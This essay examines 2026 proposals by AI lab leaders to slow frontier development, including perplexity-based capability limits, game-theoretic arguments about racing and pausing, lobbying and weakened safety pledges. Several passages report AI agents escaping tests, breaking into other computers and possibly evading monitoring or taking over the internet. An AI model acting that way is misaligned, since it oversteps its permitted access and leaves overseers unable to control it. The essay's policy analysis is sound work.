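On September 12 Amodei published an essay. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

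| Step | What it involves | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside inspectors get ongoing, employee-like access to each lab | None for Anthropic, which committed to it at once |
| Democratic coordination | Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Other labs join, with government support where the law is an obstacle |
| Global coordination | Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments | Countries can check that others comply |

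Amodei said explicitly that pacing didn't mean halting training. He still thought the pause that Musk and others had requested in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. But he now thought one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with him within hours.

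### A speed limit, and an argument about the speedometer

Altman and Brockman made their own proposal on November 30. They wanted the labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also called it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

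They suggested perplexity as the yardstick, as Pachocki had the week before. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, they are as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Better models have lower scores.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, answered on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own scores, said he was eager to collaborate, and listed three drawbacks. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his examples. First, perplexity doesn't capture what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal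 measure of general ability, while o3 scored 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, he thought labs could easily make their perplexity scores look worse without making the model any weaker. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior.

The first objection is strong. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the second objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They note that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that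 never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look less capable than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing.

Kaplan wanted labs to also track a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions are sensible, but each side also had an interest in which measure was chosen. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) observed that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces, which makes each piece easier to predict, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit than OpenAI. However, both labs published numbers that help their competitors.

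### The founders' explanation

The leaders say that they are stuck in a coordination problem. Suppose two labs can each pause or race, and score the results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Lab A's score comes first:

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose whether to race or pause, and a higher score means a better outcome for that lab. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both get 2, although they would each have got 3 if both had paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

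A law can change the answer. Suppose a government takes 2 points from any lab that races:

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Lab A races** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Now each lab does better by pausing, whatever the other does. Any penalty above 1 point works if inspectors always catch the offender. If they catch only some offenders, the penalty times the chance of being caught has to exceed 1 point. A 2-point penalty therefore works only if inspectors catch more than half of offenders, while a 10-point penalty works if they catch more than one in ten.

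Verification can help even without a law. Suppose the scores are monthly, the labs have agreed to pause for a year, and each will start racing if it catches the other cheating. A cheater gains 1 point in each month it goes unnoticed, then loses 1 point in each remaining month because both labs are racing. A lab that cheats from the start comes out ahead only if it goes unnoticed for more than six months. The agreement is weakest at the end, when a lab that is about to win has little to fear from retaliation.

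Inspectors might do this by checking how a lab uses its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log all its computing work and disclose the share used to make models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat, which would be accurate enough to detect that drop.

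Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four versions of a joint pause, from a voluntary one backed by public pressure to one required by law, and identifies antitrust law as a particular problem. Amodei therefore has a legitimate reason to ask for government support.

But the first table assumes something about motives. It gives a lab 4 points for racing while its rival pauses, so the lab would rather be alone in front than have everyone slow down. A founder who thought his own superintelligence might well kill everyone wouldn't find that so attractive. Replace the 4 with 2.5, and each lab prefers to pause if the other does. It should pause whenever it thinks the chance that the other will is above two thirds:

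3q + 1(1 − q) > 2.5q + 2(1 − q), so q > 2/3

In this version, the labs need good reason to trust each other, but nobody has to punish them. Amodei seemed to describe something like this at Davos, when he was confident that he and Hassabis could work things out. A founder who insists that only a law could stop him is saying either that he doesn't trust his rivals or that he would rather win than have everyone be careful.

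### Less flattering explanations

The simplest alternative is that the leaders don't mean it. Trent, a blogger, calls existential risk Anthropic's product and thinks that slowing the "frontier" protects the companies already there from competitors. This applies the marketing theory to policy. Insincere leaders would ask for things they didn't expect to get, lobby against rules that might pass, and delay a model only when it suited them.

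Commercial pressure could explain why labs keep building even if their leaders sincerely want a slower pace. A lab with investors, customers and enormous bills would welcome a rule that slowed it and all its competitors equally, make only delays it could afford, and abandon promises that became expensive. The coordination account predicts almost the same behavior. The two explanations predict different behavior when a lab could afford to slow down by itself, because its leader would do so if they mainly feared a catastrophe but not if they mainly needed revenue.

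Someone attached to being first would accept limits that kept the labs in their current order but resist any that meant helping a competitor win. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. Amodei's timing is suspicious, although the leading lab is the only one that can directly slow the frontier by slowing down.

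### Law and lobbying

Anthropic has the strongest record of support for binding law. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, asks for government power to block dangerous models, with fines that are based on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, made by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic earned over 30 times the $500 million threshold in the first half of 2026, so the rules would apply to it but not to small competitors. The company also opposed letting Congress override state safety laws unless the federal law was at least as strong.

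OpenAI's position on regulation has shifted. Altman asked Congress for a licensing system in 2023. The next year his company opposed California's SB 1047, and in 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws. That May he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. He may have changed his mind as the models improved, but he has been least enthusiastic about regulation when a particular bill was close to passing.

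Musk supported SB 1047, which counts in his favor because it would have covered xAI.

Political donations show the same split. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a group that wants a single national standard and has campaigned against a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Brockman's donation was personal, and a single standard could be strict. Still, the donation is hard to reconcile with the proposal he signed in November 2026, because state laws were then almost the only binding AI safety rules in the country.

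### What did they delay?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their own work. OpenAI paused training after the July break-in. It says it also paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from another test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on September 2 that Anthropic had stopped some training too.

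These pauses are evidence that the leaders' calls for a slower pace are not purely insincere. But the pauses followed incidents, and any company might stop an AI system that had just broken into someone else's computers, if only to avoid being sued.

Anthropic's later delay is better evidence. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the change. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

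Six weeks is a real sacrifice if the leading lab is only a few months ahead. The 14-day waiting period is a much smaller one. If a lab built a new model for its own research every three months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 15%. Both periods are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

He announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares were still well above their offering price that Friday, so investors evidently didn't punish the company much. This suggests Anthropic could slow down somewhat more than commercial pressure would seem to allow, though investors would surely have reacted worse to a two-year delay.

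### What happened to the written promises?

OpenAI made an unusual promise in its 2018 charter. It would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter gave the example of a project with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Because the promise asks founders to give up the lead for safety, it almost exactly tests whether they want influence for its own sake.

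OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It came closest during the weekend in 2023 when its directors considered merging with Anthropic, and most of those directors soon lost their seats. Under the clause, OpenAI itself decides which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are to building AGI. By 2026 Anthropic was arguably ahead and said that AI was speeding up its research, but Altman proposed limits on everyone and kept competing.

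Altman has a fair reason to prefer that. The clause made sense when people expected one project to win. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) presents concentrated power as a danger in itself, and a merger of the two leading labs would concentrate it further. But the same reasoning also lets him stay in charge of one of those labs.

Anthropic also weakened a promise, made in its 2023 safety policy, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced this with a policy of publishing safety plans and risk reports, and considering a delay if it was leading the race and thought the danger was serious. Kaplan told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Ten months later he offered to work on shared limits. The two positions are consistent, but people who joined Anthropic because of the 2023 promise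 had reason to feel misled.

The other labs have moved in the same direction. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. Less than a year later, Google DeepMind wrote that it might not apply its own safety rules unless others adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. xAI published a draft policy on time, then missed its own deadline for the final one.

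In each of these cases except xAI's, the company changed its promise to stop into something closer to a promise to stop if its competitors do. A prisoner's dilemma would produce this change, and so would a wish to keep selling. Insincerity explains it less well, because a company that never meant its promises could have left them in place until someone tried to enforce them.

### Should a worried lab stop by itself?

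Landymore finds it absurd that the head of one of the biggest AI companies worries in public about the speed of AI, as if nobody could do anything about it. Altman can slow OpenAI down whenever he likes, and Amodei can do the same at Anthropic. Critics argue that if the two men believe their own warnings, they should stop without waiting for a treaty.

A lab that stopped building would remove one competitor, and its decision would also be far more convincing to legislators than another essay, because it would cost billions of dollars. The decision might also encourage worried employees at other labs to demand the same. And if the lab is less careful than it thinks, stopping would remove the danger from its own models, whatever the others do.

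Amodei (2026) replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, and that a careful lab can make the whole industry safer. For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. A lab that had stopped building would attract fewer recruits and have less to teach its rivals. He admits that this approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

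The most common version of this reply is about China. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must lead in AI, and that they already have a substantial lead in computing power. If every American lab stopped for years, Chinese labs could catch up, and they have their own reasons to keep going. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't stop alone, since OpenAI, Google and xAI would still be working and China would still be behind them. To justify continuing in that case, Amodei has to claim that his American rivals are less careful than he is, which is the "better us" argument again.

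If the American labs slowed down together, however, how long they could do so would depend heavily on China. A lead of several months over China would allow a pause of perhaps that length. Anything longer would need an agreement with China and some way to check it. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them, but neither the hotline nor these steps would stop a race yet.

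A lab could also slow down without stopping. It could keep selling its current models and move most of its research computers to safety work or to serving customers. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, a company uses 51% of its computing power to serve customers and 20% to develop better models. Such a lab would fall behind gradually, but it would still have revenue and could keep studying advanced systems. The leading labs could do some of this without a law, and so far they have done it for weeks at a time.

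Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Most of the people who would have to reach that conclusion helped found the company and own large stakes in it. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic have less to lose, but they can only report what they find; they can't order the company to stop.
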